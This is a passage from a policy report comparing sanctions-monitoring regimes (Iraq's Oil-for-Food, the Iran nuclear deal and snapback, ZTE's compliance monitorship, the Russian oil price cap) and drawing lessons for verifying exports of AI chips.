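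An automatic hold pauses deliveries when a stated event occurs, such as a refused visit, an overdue report or a serial number that turns up in the wrong country. Nobody has to prove a breach or win a vote first. The boxed chips of September 2024 could have triggered a hold before most of the $4.8 billion of purchases, but it would have had to cover subsidiaries and sales through other suppliers to stop them.

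But a data centre that is still under construction also has chips in boxes. If 5 buyers in 100 were diverting chips, and the trigger caught 4 of them but also went off for a tenth of the honest ones, it would stop deliveries to about 13 or 14 buyers, of whom 9 or 10 had done nothing wrong. A hold is easier to justify if it is short and the buyer can end it with evidence, for instance by letting an inspector read the serial numbers on its racks. Nvidia reportedly took a much blunter step after the November 2026 rules by telling manufacturers to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which stopped supply to buyers whom nobody suspected.

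A hold on deliveries also shifts the harm from a slow investigation to the buyer, who has little reason to hurry while deliveries continue. Megaspeed announced on 12 November 2026 that an American law firm would make a full inventory of its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That was 26 months after the reported visit to its Malaysian data centre. A buyer whose next shipment depended on the inventory would have had good reason to finish it in weeks.

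## Relief under international inspection: Iraq and Iran

The United Nations Security Council has twice eased heavy sanctions on a country while outsiders inspected what it bought, sold or built. From 1996 to 2003 Iraq could sell oil to pay for food, medicine and other civilian goods. From January 2016 Iran could trade and use its money abroad much more freely, in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Unlike BIS, which answers to one government, the monitors in Iraq and Iran depended on governments that often disagreed. Any of the five permanent members of the 15-member Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) can veto a resolution.

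### How Oil-for-Food worked

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. It kept the ban after the war to make Iraq give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In May 1996 Iraq accepted the Oil-for-Food Programme, under which it sold $64.2 billion of oil. The money went into a UN-controlled escrow account at the French bank BNP.

The UN later asked Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, to lead an inquiry into the programme. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (2005) describes how the UN planned to divide the money. More than half would buy goods for central and southern Iraq, 13% would go to the Kurdish north, and at least a quarter would compensate victims of the war. The UN kept 2.2% for its own costs and 0.8% for weapons inspections.

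A company that wanted Iraqi oil first registered through its own government's mission to the UN, then signed a contract with Iraq's state oil marketing company. UN oil experts checked that the contract used that month's price formula. A committee of diplomats from all 15 Council members, called the 661 Committee after the resolution that created it, had to approve the formula. Inspectors from the Dutch company Saybolt watched the tankers load at the two permitted outlets, and the buyer's bank paid the full price into escrow.

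Iraq's ministries chose the suppliers of imports, but the goods had to be on a distribution plan that the UN Secretary-General had approved. UN staff checked each contract's price and paperwork. The contract went ahead unless a member of the 661 Committee objected within a set time. The bank paid the supplier only after inspectors had certified the goods at the border. According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, from May 2002 the committee had to consider only contracts for items on a Goods Review List, which covered civilian products with possible military uses.

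### Where the checks failed

Iraq still collected about $1.8 billion from the programme, according to the Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005). A year earlier, the CIA had estimated $1.7 billion, the Council on Foreign Relations notes. Most of the money came from imports. From 2000, Iraq's ministries demanded a kickback of about 10% from suppliers, on top of inflated fees for transport inside the country. A supplier with $1 million of goods could write a contract for $1.1 million, collect that sum from the escrow account and pay $100,000 into an account that Iraq controlled. The goods were real and matched the paperwork, so border inspectors had no reason to object.

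Iraq collected kickbacks on the contracts of 2,253 companies, about 62% of the 3,614 that the inquiry counted as suppliers. Some of these companies may not have known about the payments, because agents sometimes paid without telling them. UN staff saw signs of the scheme and sent the 661 Committee at least 70 reports questioning contract prices in 2001 and 2002, but its members appear to have put only one of those contracts on hold.

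Iraq earned much less, about $229 million, by secretly charging oil buyers an extra 10 to 30 cents a barrel. Buyers could afford this only if the official price was below the market price. If a barrel was worth $20 and the UN had approved $19.60 (invented prices), a buyer could pay Iraq 25 cents and still gain 15 cents. In October 2001 Britain and the United States began withholding approval of the price until the oil had been loaded, when they could see what it was worth. That removed much of the gap between the official and market prices, fewer companies bought Iraqi oil, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in the autumn of 2002.

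The 661 Committee acted only by consensus, so Britain and the United States could block an oil price over Russian and Chinese objections. The same rule protected Iraq when the committee needed to agree on a remedy for surcharges. Russia said there wasn't enough evidence of them, and the committee did little more than warn buyers. Syria, which was importing Iraqi oil illegally through a pipeline, joined the Council in 2002 and could then block any inquiry into its own trade.

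The inquiry also found conflicts of interest among the people running the checks:

- BNP ran the escrow account for the UN but also financed private oil buyers. It and its affiliates issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit for the oil. It therefore knew which large traders stood behind small shell companies, but it kept its clients' confidence and did not tell the UN.
- Benon Sevan, the UN official in charge of the programme, secretly benefited from Iraqi oil allocations.
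- A Saybolt inspector took a bribe to let a tanker load extra oil. This happened twice, before the ship's captain alerted the authorities.

Even perfect inspections would have missed most of Iraq's illegal income, because the inspectors' mandate covered only goods and oil sold through the programme. Between 1997 and 2003, Iraq earned another $8.4 billion from oil sold outside the programme, mainly to Jordan, Syria and Turkey. The inquiry's estimate of Iraqi production implies that about 640 million barrels were available for this trade, compared with 3.4 billion sold officially. Trucks carried smuggled oil across borders where inspectors were checking legal imports. The Council knew about the trade, and the United States tolerated Jordan's and Turkey's share because both countries were allies.

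### What the weapons controls achieved

The escrow account was nevertheless mostly effective. Iraq recovered less than 3% of its official oil revenue through surcharges and kickbacks, and could spend the rest only on approved contracts. The Independent Inquiry Committee concluded that the programme had helped to prolong the sanctions and prevent Iraq from obtaining weapons of mass destruction.

Stronger evidence came from the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons after the 2003 invasion. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. But it is hard to say how much of this was due to checks on imports. UN inspectors had already dismantled much of the weapons industry, American aircraft had bombed some of what remained, and Saddam Hussein had his own reasons to wait until sanctions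 ended.

The controls also held up civilian supplies. By 2002 members of the 661 Committee, chiefly the United States, had put about $5 billion of contracts on hold, often because an item such as a water pump or a truck might have a military use. Iraq's civilian ministries did buy vehicles and other supplies for the defence ministry and the intelligence services, and trucks were the most common example, according to the inquiry.

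Weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. The restrictions on Iraq had worked, but the governments that imposed them no longer had the evidence to see this. During those four years Western governments came to believe that Iraq was rebuilding its arsenal, and the renewed inspections did not persuade the United States otherwise before it invaded.

### Iran: verify first, then pay

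In 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3–5%, and weapons need about 90%. Iran promised to enrich to no more than 3.67%, to keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium gas, and to run no more than 5,060 centrifuges, the machines that do the enriching.

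Iran had to act before it received sanctions relief. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia, and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, confirmed these steps on 16 January 2016, and the main sanctions ended the same day. Relief depended on the inspectors' findings rather than Iran's own account, and it came without months of waiting for a separate political decision.

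Negotiators had already tried the method on a smaller scale under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014. Since 2013 American law had forced countries that bought Iranian oil to keep the payments in local accounts. Iran could spend the money only on goods from the country holding it, or on food and medicine. The deal gave Iran $4.2 billion of this money in eight instalments over six months. Two $450 million instalments depended on the IAEA confirming that Iran had diluted first half and then all of an agreed quantity of its uranium enriched to 20%. If Iran had stopped diluting, Washington could have withheld the next payment.

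Restricted accounts also let a government block money it has already released, as long as the money has not been spent. In September 2023, as part of a prisoner exchange, the United States let South Korea transfer $6 billion of Iranian money to accounts in Qatar for humanitarian purchases. After Hamas attacked Israel that October, American and Qatari officials agreed to stop Iran from using the money, which was still in the accounts.

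The agreement was meant to give other governments time to react if Iran broke it. American officials estimated that, without the agreement's limits, Iran would need two to three months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and that the limits would lengthen this to at least a year. If inspectors detected a breach within weeks, governments would have most of a year left to respond.

### The procurement channel and the 24 days

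Iran still needed foreign equipment that could also serve a weapons programme, such as special valves and pumps. Under Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the agreement, the exporting country had to propose each sale to the Council. A working group of the parties had 20 working days to review it, or 30 if one of them asked for more time. If the group recommended approval, the sale went through unless the Council passed a resolution against it within five working days. An exporter could expect an answer in about seven weeks. The supplier's government could check how Iran used dual-use goods, and the IAEA could visit the sites where Iran used specialised nuclear equipment.

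Few countries used the channel. In its first three years, governments submitted only a few dozen proposals, and the Council approved most of them. The low number alone doesn't show whether Iran was buying little, exporters were avoiding Iran altogether, or some buyers were going around the channel.

Declared nuclear sites were under near-constant watch. In 2018 the IAEA's director general said that its inspectors were spending 3,000 days a year in Iran and had placed about 2,000 tamper-proof seals on material and equipment. For a suspicious site that Iran had not declared, the agreement set a timetable:

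1. The IAEA explained its concern and asked for access. Iran and the agency had 14 days to agree on a solution.
2. If they failed, a joint commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by consensus or by at least five votes.
3. Iran had three more days to comply.

The United States, the EU and the three European states together held five votes, so Russia, China and Iran could not block a decision. But after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, the Europeans had only four.

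Critics said Iran could clean up a site in 24 days. It could remove equipment in that time, but uranium is much harder to get rid of. In February 2019 inspectors took samples at a warehouse in Tehran, months after Israel had publicly identified it and satellite images had shown people clearing it out. The samples contained particles of processed uranium.

Delay was a bigger problem in practice. In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two other undeclared sites, and Iran did not let inspectors in until August and September. No party publicly invoked the 24-day timetable, and the agency relied on its ordinary treaty powers and diplomatic pressure. Inspectors still found uranium particles at both sites, despite a delay of more than seven months.

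### Expiry dates

| Restriction | Planned duration |
|---|---|
| UN arms embargo | Until October 2020 |
| UN limits on ballistic missile activity | Until October 2023 |
| Procurement channel and snapback | Until October 2025 |
| Limit of 5,060 centrifuges in use | 10 years |
| Limits on enrichment level and stockpile, and the 24-day procedure | 15 years |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | 20 years |
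| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | 25 years |

Opponents argued that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then build a large programme legally. Supporters replied that the most intrusive monitoring would last longest, and that Iran would remain bound by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose ban on weapons has no end date.

The limits did not last long enough to settle the argument. The IAEA had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying when the United States withdrew and restored its own sanctions. From July 2019 Iran broke the limits one by one, openly at first. Inspectors confirmed the first breach, of the stockpile limit, on the day Iran announced it. By April 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Monitoring had worked as designed, but it could not keep Iran to the deal after the United States withdrew.

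### Snapback

Resolution 2231 allowed a single party to bring back the old UN sanctions, even if Russia or China objected. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* summarises the procedure. In practice it had four steps:

1. A party to the agreement notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, which started a 30-day clock.
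2. A Council member could propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody did so within 10 days, the Council's president had to.
3. The Council voted. Like any other substantive resolution, it needed nine votes and no veto.
4. If no such resolution passed within the 30 days, the sanctions returned automatically.

The important choice was to require a Council vote to keep the relief. Russia could have vetoed new sanctions, but it could not stop the old ones from returning if the Council did nothing. Britain or France could have vetoed any extension of the relief.

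Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, 51 days before their power to do so would expire. On 19 September only four Security Council members voted to continue the relief, so the resolution failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the arrangement by six months failed a week later with the same four votes in favour. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September.

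Russia, China and Iran say that snapback did not restore the UN sanctions. At the Council's debate in March 2026, Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use snapback by breaking their own commitments. On this view, resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025. Iran repeated the argument in a letter of 2 December 2026, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

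The resolution's text gives the Europeans the better case. It required only that a participating state give notice of what it believed was a serious breach, and Iran held more than 40 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium. When the United States tried to use snapback in 2020, 13 of the other 14 Council members rejected the attempt because Washington had left the agreement, which the Europeans never did. Russia has a fair complaint that the Europeans kept some sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023, but the resolution did not require a state to have kept its own commitments before using snapback.

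### The position in late 2026

The sanctions have been formally restored, but the UN has no working body to monitor them. The responsible committee has no chair and cannot carry out any work, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In April 2026 Russia and China rejected all eight candidates for the committee's panel of experts, and on 17 September they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. A week before the veto, the American ambassador had said that the committee was reconstituted and at work (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026), which contradicts The National's report.

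Snapback escaped the veto because it was designed to, but the monitoring lacked the same protection, so Russia and China could stop the panel without having to lift the sanctions. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every UN member. But governments that think they expired are unlikely to search ships for Iranian arms, and no UN experts will report on them if they don't. By 1 October, Washington was seeking a replacement for the panel, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). France mentioned as a model the monitoring team that 11 countries set up for North Korea after Russia ended UN monitoring there in 2024.

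Nuclear inspection has largely stopped as well. Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and the next month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. Britain told the Council in September 2026 that Iran had since admitted inspectors to only one nuclear facility, the Bushehr power station. The IAEA says it has lost "continuity of knowledge" about Iran's enriched uranium, meaning the unbroken record of its location and quantity.

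The last reported figure for Iran's stockpile was 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA uses 25 kg as the amount from which a state might make a bomb, so Iran may have enough for about ten. In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. It was the first such referral in 20 years, according to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026).

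Iran says it can't allow normal inspections while the threat of attack remains. In a note its state broadcaster published in November, Iran complained that nothing guarantees its enemies won't use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. The fear is reasonable, since the United States sits on the IAEA's board and has bombed the sites. But the lack of access would hide any attempt to move the uranium or enrich it further.

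### What carries over to AI chips

Iraq earned about $4.60 from smuggling for every dollar it skimmed from the legal oil-for-food programme. Inspectors who visit only licensed H200 buyers could likewise miss the larger trade, because even an accurate account of every licensed chip would not cover those that came through Malaysia. BIS would learn more by asking about every advanced chip at a site, whichever licence brought the inspector there.

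Chip prices are easier to check than the prices of most of Iraq's imports were. Oil was a standard product with a known price, which is why Britain and the United States could end the surcharge. The H200 is also a standard product, so an official could notice if a distributor sold it far below its value in China. A buyer could more easily hide a payment in the cost of installation or maintenance, much as Iraq hid kickbacks in "after-sales-service" fees.

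The UN also used 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue to pay for weapons inspections. The same charge on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia reported selling to China in one quarter would have raised about $19 million for inspections. Congress would probably have to change the law first, because BIS is not allowed to charge for licences.

Other parts of the Iranian system depended on treaty rights. Iran has had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA since 1974, which obliges it to declare its nuclear material and admit inspectors. If Iran breaks that obligation, as it has, the agency's board can say so and refer the case to the Security Council. No treaty requires China or Malaysia to admit inspectors to a data centre, so BIS needs their consent to inspect one.

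Chips are easier to count than uranium because each server has a serial number, while inspectors must weigh, sample and measure nuclear material and allow for small errors. But measuring uranium also shows much about what its owner has done with it, because enrichment changes the material. A chip that has trained a model for a military laboratory is physically the same as one that has ranked videos, and the customer can copy the finished model elsewhere and delete the logs.

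The 24-day procedure would therefore be much weaker for computing. At a third of full speed, 10,000 H200s could perform about 7 × 10^24 operations in that time, enough to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 about twice. Inspectors who arrived on the last day might find every chip in place and no sign of the work. To check how the chips had been used, they would need records made during training, such as usage logs that the operator could not alter, and would have to arrange for these before the chips were switched on.

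Slowing a breach to give governments time to respond works only partly for chips. Uranium enriched to 20% is not yet a bomb, so inspectors who notice a breach early can still prevent one from being built. Computing power is useful from the first hour, and there is no single threshold above which a developer has too much. Officials could still limit how many chips a buyer can misuse before they are likely to notice, but this would only limit the damage, whereas the Iranian agreement aimed to prevent it.

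Inspectors monitoring chips could also lose continuity of knowledge. If they regained access to a data centre after a year, they could check serial numbers against their old list to see which machines were missing, but they would have no comparable way to find out what the remaining machines had computed during that year.

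## Monitors inside companies and signed declarations: ZTE and the Russian oil price cap

The inspectors in Iraq and Iran worked for international bodies, but governments can also leave much of the checking to private parties. American officials and a federal judge put monitors inside the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE at the company's expense. Western governments asked the companies that traded, shipped and insured Russian oil to collect signed declarations about its price.

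### ZTE's settlement and two false letters

From about 2010 ZTE bought American electronics and shipped them to Iran through front companies. On 8 March 2016 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put ZTE on the Entity List, which threatened to cut it off from its American suppliers. Sixteen days later BIS issued a temporary general licence that let those suppliers keep selling to it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016). BIS extended the licence four times, finally to 29 March 2017 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Temporary General License*, 2017).

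In March 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty, admitted 380 violations of export rules and agreed to pay $892 million. Early in 2016 it had set up a team to destroy records of its Iranian business, and each member faced a penalty of 1 million yuan (about $150,000) for talking about it. BIS also held in reserve for seven years a further $300 million fine and a ban on receiving anything covered by US export rules. If ZTE broke the settlement, BIS could impose these penalties without proving a new smuggling case.

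ZTE had to submit six audits of its export controls, the first three by a monitor answering to the federal court in Dallas. *ZTE Update* (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) describes how Judge Ed Kinkeade rejected the monitor whom ZTE and the Justice Department had agreed on. He chose James Stanton, a Texas lawyer. Stanton hired two firms of export-control specialists in June 2017, but they left in August after clashing with him. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Stanton had at first restricted the specialists' access to ZTE's documents and officials (*U.S. experts resign from monitoring China's ZTE Corp*).

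In letters in November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. On 2 February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for each person's job title, pay and bonuses. A month later ZTE admitted that the letters were false. It had only just sent the reprimands, and all but one of the relevant employees had received their 2016 bonus. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) imposed the ban in full on 15 April.

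BIS imposed the ban only 72 days after its request, but it had waited 14 months after the first letter to make that request. According to the order, BIS's request exposed the lie, while the court later credited the monitor. Both accounts could be right, because the monitor's first audit reached BIS in January 2018, shortly before the request.

### Why the threat worked, and why the ban was short

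ZTE had asked BIS for leniency, arguing that nobody would rationally risk a ban "which would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid cutting some bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. It also reasoned that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million probably would not either.

ZTE was right about the danger of a ban. In early May, within four weeks of its start, the company announced that its main operations had ceased, according to Thompson Hine's *Department of Commerce Announces Sanctions Deal with China's ZTE* (2018). The company depended on American processors, optical parts and software, and the ban also stopped suppliers from servicing what it already had. ZTE had no wind-down period, whereas temporary licences later gave Huawei more than a year to prepare.

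The threat was less credible as a lasting punishment. On 13 May President Trump announced that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and complained of "too many jobs in China lost". BIS lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days, although the order was due to run until March 2025. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped the provision from the final defence bill. A buyer watching this could conclude that BIS was able to stop a large Chinese company within weeks, but that the company might still negotiate an end to the ban.

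### The June 2018 agreement

ZTE settled by paying a $1 billion fine and accepting stricter supervision. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Superseding Settlement Agreement* also required the company to replace both boards of directors within 30 days and dismiss its senior leadership. The table compares the main monitoring terms with those of the original settlement, which BIS approved in its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*.

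| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine held in reserve | $300 million, which ZTE kept | $400 million, in escrow at an American bank |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Audits | Six | Nine |
| Who chose the auditor | The judge for three years, then BIS from ZTE's candidates | The judge for the court's term, then BIS alone |
| Where evidence of a breach went | Usually to ZTE's lawyers, who had 14 business days to tell BIS | To BIS and ZTE promptly |
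| Visits in China | Through China's Ministry of Commerce | Outside that arrangement for deals after 2 March 2017 |

The escrow account made a penalty easier to collect, because an American bank had to pay when BIS ordered it to. Otherwise BIS would have had to demand the money from a company in Shenzhen. BIS could also take part of the $400 million for a lesser breach. This made the deposit easier to use than the ban, which hurt ZTE's suppliers and customers as well as ZTE. But by BIS's own reasoning in April, a fine of that size would not have reformed ZTE, so the ban remained the main deterrent.

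The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) announced that August that it had chosen Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, as special compliance coordinator. ZTE pays him and a staff of at least six, but he reports equally to the company and to BIS. ZTE may not hire him for five years after the order ends. He has a right of access to all personnel, records and premises related to export compliance, which no official has at a typical chip buyer in China.

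Two weaknesses remained. ZTE could still withhold documents from BIS as Chinese state secrets, though it had to list them and say that it had asked Beijing to release them. The agreement on visits bound ZTE but not the Chinese government, which decides whether American inspectors can enter the country.

### What the monitors reported

In October 2018 Kinkeade extended Stanton's term to March 2022 and gave him powers to match Howard's, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018). For a while, this made ZTE cooperate better and let Stanton audit its businesses worldwide.

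Cooperation declined again around March 2021, according to the judge's order in *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022). Stanton reported that ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at all its subsidiaries, had failed to correct improper exports of controlled goods, and relied on compliance software that was flawed or untested. The Justice Department told the court that it was not in a position to establish these violations and that Howard should review them.

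As a result, the final hearing was about visas. Prosecutors had charged the former head of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey with helping to bring in Chinese researchers on visas that required them to work at Georgia Tech, a university in Atlanta. Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* reported that Kinkeade found ZTE legally responsible for the laboratory head's actions but took no further action. ZTE had already served the maximum term of probation and paid the maximum fine, so there were few further penalties he could impose. Probation ended on 22 March 2022, but the agreement with Commerce continued.

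The judge acknowledged that ZTE's export controls had been "effectively nonexistent" in 2017 and had since improved, but noted that the executives whom Commerce forced out had chosen their own successors. Senator Marco Rubio, who wanted ZTE back on the Entity List, quoted the judge's one-word summary of the company's compliance, "sometimes", in a 2022 letter to the two departments.

Outsiders can't judge how good the monitoring was because the court sealed nearly all the filings and hearings without explanation, according to the Reporters Committee's *United States v. ZTE Corporation*. Dow Jones and Reuters asked the court to unseal them in June 2022, partly because of reports that Stanton had a personal relationship with the court. Torres (2022), in *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*, concludes that monitors do improve corporate behaviour, but the public evidence for this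 is mostly a few paragraphs by the judge.

Howard's term should run until 2028. This matters for AI chips because BIS approved a unit of ZTE, among other buyers, to buy H200s in 2026. The 2018 agreement makes ZTE's compliance a condition of any export licence it receives, and ZTE's reporting duties cover its subsidiaries, so BIS should be able to learn more about that buyer than about Tencent or BYD. Neither BIS nor ZTE has said whether the coordinator checks the chips.

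### Declarations about the price of oil

The price cap on Russian crude oil took effect on 5 December 2022. The G7 countries, the European Union and Australia wanted Russia to keep exporting, so that world prices wouldn't jump, but to earn less. They allowed their companies to ship, insure and finance Russian crude bound for other countries only if the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. Caps on refined products followed in February 2023. The caps relied on the West's dominance of shipping services, since clubs of shipowners based mostly in Europe insured about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

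An insurer in London doesn't normally see what an Indian refiner pays a Russian seller. OFAC therefore divided companies by how much they know about the price, as Steptoe's *OFAC Publishes Determination and Guidance on Implementing the Price Cap Policy* explains. Oil traders and brokers see the price in the course of business, so they had to keep invoices or contracts. Banks and shipping agents sometimes see it, so they had to ask customers for these documents or, where that wasn't practicable, for a signed declaration. Shipowners, insurers and the registries that flag ships could rely on declarations alone. All had to keep their records for five years.

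In return, OFAC offered a safe harbour. Breaches of American sanctions normally carry strict liability, so a company can be penalised for a breach it didn't know about. The safe harbour protected a company that had collected its records in good faith if somebody else had falsified them. According to Mondaq's *OFAC Releases Price Cap Determination and Guidance*, a customer's refusal to provide the documents might indicate a sale above the cap.

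An insurer could collect a customer's declaration once, at the annual renewal of a policy, as JD Supra describes. Most ship liability policies renew on 20 February. In February 2023 Urals, Russia's main export grade, sold for about $50 a barrel, so a customer could truthfully promise to respect the $60 cap. By that autumn Urals was well above $60, and the insurer might still have had only the February promise.

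### What customs records showed

Economists including Tania Babina and Oleg Itskhoki compared the $60 cap with the prices of individual shipments in Russian customs records. They found that Russia earned about $74 a barrel on average in the four weeks after the cap began. Oil from the Baltic and Black Sea, which had lost its European buyers, sold at large discounts, while nearly all the crude from Pacific ports sold for more than the cap.

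A sale above $60 broke the rule only if a company from a participating country provided a service. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics matched shipments with tankers and found that companies from these countries owned or insured the tankers that carried roughly half of the Pacific crude in early 2023. Some of those companies must have received false declarations or not asked for any. Customs prices are imperfect evidence, because a Russian exporter may misstate a price to shift profit to a trading company abroad, but the gap of $10 or more was too wide for small errors to explain.

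Governments reacted slowly. OFAC first imposed sanctions for breaches of the crude cap in October 2023, on the owners of two tankers that had carried oil priced above $75 and $80 a barrel while using American services. It then sent questions to the managers of about 100 ships. By August 2024, the British Treasury had opened 52 company investigations and closed 15 of them, but had not imposed any fines.

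Russia also avoided the declarations by using ships that needed no Western services. By August 2023 almost three-quarters of its seaborne crude travelled without Western insurance, according to the Financial Times. The main group of ship insurers told a British parliamentary committee that about 800 tankers had left its members because of the cap, and that the cap looked increasingly unenforceable. The insurers had an interest in saying this, but the shift away from Western insurance supports their claim.

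### Tighter declarations, then different prices

OFAC tightened its paperwork rules in December 2023. Thompson Hine's *OFAC Updates Its Guidance on the Price Caps on Russian Oil* (2024) reports that companies had to obtain a declaration each time a ship loaded Russian oil. They also had to keep or share an itemised list of other costs, such as freight and insurance. Finkelstein explains that sellers had used opaque charges to hide prices above the cap. In an invented example, a trader could declare $60 a barrel for the oil and charge $20 a barrel for freight that cost $12. On a cargo of 700,000 barrels, the extra $8 a barrel would be worth $5.6 million to a seller that controlled the shipping company.

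The coalition's members then stopped using the same cap. The EU and Britain lowered their cap on crude to $47.60 in September 2025, and the EU adopted a formula that keeps its cap 15% below the average market price. The formula lowered the EU cap to $44.10 in February 2026. The United States kept its cap at $60. After September 2025, a declaration that oil had sold for $55 could satisfy American rules but show a breach of European ones, so an insurer had to know whose rules covered each party to the voyage.

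Governments also began to rely less on prices. The EU had blacklisted nearly 600 tankers by the end of 2025, and that October the United States sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies. An insurer can check a ship's identification number against a list without trusting its customer. In February 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the cap with a full ban on maritime services for Russian crude, which would require proof of where oil came from but not of its price. But the United States eased its restrictions that year with waivers such as General License 135.

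### The same method for chips

Under the remote access rule of November 2026, data centres are asked to tell their suppliers about customers in a similar way. The table compares this rule with ZTE's duties, the oil declarations and the certificates for H200 licences.

| Statement | Who signs | Who bears the penalty | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE's compliance certificates | Its chief executive and chief legal officer | ZTE, through the escrow and the ban | The coordinator and BIS |
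| Oil price declaration | Usually a trader or the company that hired the ship | The signer, if officials can reach it | Anyone with customs data or market prices |
| Data centre's account of its customers | The data centre | The data centre, and the supplier if it should have known | Officials with access to billing and ownership records |
| H200 licence certificate | The exporter | The exporter | BIS for the chips, hardly anyone for their use in China |

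An outsider can check an oil declaration against published prices. If Urals trades at $80, a contract at $60 looks suspicious whoever signed it. A cloud customer's declaration has no similar benchmark, and it may look the same whether the customer's real owner is in Singapore or Shanghai. But data centre owners have more to lose than oil traders. A trading company in Dubai can close after a few cargoes, while a data centre owner has a building full of expensive equipment and will probably want more chips. Russia could also replace Western tankers with old ones it bought, but data centres have few good substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

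Suppliers in both systems can escape liability if a customer deceives them. This is fair to honest suppliers but gives them less reason to question a plausible answer. The move from annual to per-voyage oil declarations suggests that BIS could easily improve its system by requiring data centres to update their answers every quarter.

### Do declarations help prosecutors?

Declarations could be worthwhile even if they rarely stop anyone, because a false one is evidence and often an offence in itself. Investigators don't have to trace the goods. ZTE is the best example. To impose the 2018 ban, BIS needed only to compare two of the company's letters with its bonus records, and it did not trace any new shipment to Iran. BIS rules also treat a statement as continuing until the company corrects it, so ZTE remained in breach for as long as it left the false statements uncorrected.

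The same rules forbid false statements made through another person in connection with an export. A data centre operator that lied to a server maker could therefore break American law even if BIS never saw the statement. Singapore's fraud charges over servers show that a host country can also prosecute false declarations.

The oil price cap is the main evidence against the argument. Companies signed declarations for years while plenty of oil sold above the cap, yet few public penalties followed. The signers were often small companies outside the coalition, and the safe harbour protected many of the Western companies that officials could reach. In those cases, a false declaration made prosecution harder because it gave the Western company a defence.

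But few penalties can also mean that many companies obeyed. Western insurers' departure from the trade suggests that a good number preferred losing business to accepting doubtful paperwork. Regulators also have less need to prosecute when they can sanction a ship or trader instead. Neither point shows that investigators found the liars through the declarations. OFAC hasn't explained how it found the two tankers, and it could have identified them from customs data without any declaration.

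Unlike the oil traders, ZTE needed American parts, so BIS could punish it without catching any of its executives. ZTE also sent its statements to officials, who eventually checked them, whereas oil declarations usually stayed in private files. BIS has arranged for data centres' answers to stay with their suppliers, but it could still check them as it checked ZTE's statements. Each month it could choose a few answers and ask for the billing records behind them. That wouldn't require a visit abroad, and a refusal would be a reason to hold the next shipment.
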